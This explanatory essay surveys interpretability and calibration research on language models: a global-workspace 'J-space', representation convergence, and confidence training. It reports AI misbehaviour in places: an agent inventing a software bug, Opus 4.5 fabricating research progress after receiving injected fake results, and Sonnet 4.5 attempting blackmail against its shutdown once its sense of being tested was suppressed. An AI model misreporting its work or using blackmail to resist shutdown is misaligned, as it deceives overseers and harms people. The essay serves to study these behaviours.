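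Other laboratories' models may differ. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which collects responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers used Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker model. They reproduced the finding that the model handles some foreign-language tasks through concepts from another language, and found that swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. In their questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the concept in the middle step. Their test could not rule out a direct association between, say, France and Paris. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimental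 error or the weaker model. He still finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory convincing, but for now the evidence of planned rhymes comes only from Claude.

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened through training. They took partly finished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained the model only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale from 0 (open admission) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it back to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. So most of the improvement came from concepts that training had added. Nanda points out that other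 theories of how language models work could also have predicted this result, so it is only weak evidence for the J-space in particular.

### The comparison with a global workspace

*Global workspace theory* holds that the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small channel that all of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function.

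The researchers' best evidence comes from tasks that use the same fact in different ways. They showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. When it only had to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. Similarly, the model can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when researchers asked how long a line was, and swapping them changed the answer but not where the model broke lines.

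A model can hold the same fact in more than one form, and different behaviour depends on each form. Correcting one form may leave the others unchanged, so an engineer who teaches a model to state a fact correctly cannot assume that its routine behaviour will reflect the correction.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps served the same function as the J-space.

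The comparison is about function. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, with separate specialised modules and signals looping back between regions, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 vectors active at once, though many of these are aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time.

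Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, welcome the work as a landmark, but they think it has yet to fully demonstrate the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that marks conscious access in people. Newer tests on ambiguous words do show the model settling on one reading at about the layer where the J-space becomes active. In the same commentary, Butlin and three co-authors raise a more basic problem. The workspace in the classic theory coordinates separate modules, and it isn't clear what "broadcasting" would mean without them.

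Nothing guarantees that the contents of the J-space are true. A wrong concept there has the same wide influence on what the model does as a right one. For example, the later steps used "ant" just as they used "spider".

### Do separate models agree?

Representations that separately trained models share are less likely to be accidents of one training run. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Huh and colleagues with proposing in 2024 that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. If natural latents exist, models could be converging on them.

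Researchers compare two networks by how each relates the same items to one another, because the networks' units differ in number and have no particular order. Suppose one network receives 1,000 photographs and another receives their captions. A *neighbourhood* measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the percentage that match, which would be about 1% by chance. A *global* measure, such as CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

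Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even when the networks do not agree any better. Depth matters partly because researchers may compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep only the best match. Two 12-layer networks then give 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

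The remedy is to shuffle the items many times, so that each photograph is paired with a random caption, and recalculate the score each time. Only the part of the real score that exceeds these shuffled scores counts as agreement. After this correction, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Neighbourhoods still agreed significantly between models of different kinds of data, but the distances within them did not. For example, two networks might both have "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat" and "wolf" as the second nearest, but "wolf" might be twice as far from "cat" as "dog" is in one network and ten times as far in the other. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other.

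Even after the correction, it is unclear whether models really lack larger-scale agreement or whether the global measures miss it because they depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tries to distinguish these possibilities by measuring relations and distances separately, both between close neighbours and across the whole set of items. The paper, subtitled "Structure over Geometry", favours the view that models share relations more than exact distances.

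Two models could group items alike while using different variables, so even strong agreement about neighbours would not provide the guaranteed translation that natural latents do. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because language models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same errors from it. An ensemble of world models can likewise agree on a wrong prediction. Shared text less easily explains agreement between text and image models, but people chose both what to write about and what to photograph, and those choices could account for some of the agreement.

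### Measuring calibration

An agent could rely on an imperfect model more safely if it knew when the model was likely to be wrong. The usual test is *calibration*, the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers group answers by confidence and calculate

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

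Suppose a model gives ten answers and states its confidence in each.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.23. The model's average confidence (71%) exceeds its overall accuracy (60%) by only 0.11 because its underconfidence in the middle group offsets some of its overconfidence in the first.

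Ten answers are far too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gave ten answers with 60% confidence would have an average ECE of 0.12 by chance. An agent deciding which predictions to act on also needs more than a low ECE. It needs *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table had stated 60% for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been no help in identifying the four wrong answers.

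### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text and then goes through further training to make it useful. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models are generally well calibrated about the next token after the first stage, and that the further training makes their calibration significantly worse. Models also tend to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words, possibly because they imitate how people express uncertainty.

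*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models of several families and sizes on mathematics. Even before reinforcement learning, every model had an expected calibration error above 0.3, mainly because of overconfidence. Both confidence and overconfidence increased during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The poor starting scores are consistent with the earlier findings, because predicting the next token is a different task from judging whether a whole solution is correct.

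A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages a model to guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

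Engineers can also reward honest confidence directly. They subtract from the model's reward the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time loses the least by stating 60%, with an average loss of 0.24, compared with 0.36 if it states 95%.

*CALIBER* (2026) compares such rewards in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The methods differ in when the model states its confidence and what that confidence is compared with in training. Before reasoning, the model can do no better than state how often it solves questions like this one, so its success rate over a group of attempts is a sensible target. After reasoning, it should state different confidence for a right attempt and a wrong attempt at the same question, but a group average would teach it to state the same number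 for both.

Adding a reward for confidence has not fully fixed overconfidence. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, existing methods that train accuracy and confidence together cannot remove overconfidence without noticeably lowering accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the narrow range of confidence levels that models state before this training. If a model states 95% in all eight of its attempts at a question, the learning algorithm gets no evidence that 60% would have received a higher reward. The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on confidence levels derived from its own repeated attempts, so a model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten might learn to state 60%. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. However,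 good calibration on benchmarks, which have answer keys, may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody has been able to check.

### Self-correction and introspection

A model can also review its own answer without outside feedback, which can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its review fixes 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 points and loses 7, so its accuracy falls to 69%. If it spoils only 5% of the right answers, its accuracy rises to 72.5%. The result depends on whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds that models trained to follow instructions are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers, so they will tend to approve their mistakes.

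Models correct some errors unprompted. In one control test, Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a false statement, such as the wrong capital city, or with an opinion that the person described would clearly reject. The model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case, and argued for the error only 3% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen errors that the model could recognise, while its own errors often come from missing knowledge, which it cannot gain by rereading its answer.

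To check a model's report of its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is, and one way to know is to create it themselves. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then injected the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning". The model named the injected concept in about 54% of trials. When the researchers disabled the 1% of *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) that carry J-space content most strongly, the figure fell to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it, so the reports depended on what was actually in the activations.

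Models can report a concept more easily than they can explain a calculation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. If models mostly cannot report calculations outside the J-space, their explanations of those calculations will often be plausible inventions. A model can also accurately report a concept that does not match the world. For example, a model that reports an injected thought about lightning is right about its own activations, but its report is not evidence of actual lightning.

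A model's output can also be less accurate than its internal assessment. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for news of research at Anthropic and received fabricated results. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", so the model had apparently recognised the fabrication. In its reply, it left out the results without saying so and described research progress it had made up.

### Mistaking a test for a live setting

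An agent usually has to infer from the text it receives whether it is in a test or dealing with real people. Gurnee and colleagues caused Sonnet 4.5 to mistake a test for a real situation. The model normally recognised a staged scenario about its own shutdown as artificial, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed this recognition, it treated the threat as real and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

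When the concept of a test was suppressed, the model still refused in most runs, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its suspicion that it was being tested was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour. Nanda regards the experiment as confounded, because suppressing the concept also makes the model less likely to write the word "test" in its reasoning, and what it writes affects what it does next. The change in behaviour may have come partly from the missing words rather than entirely from a changed assessment of the situation.
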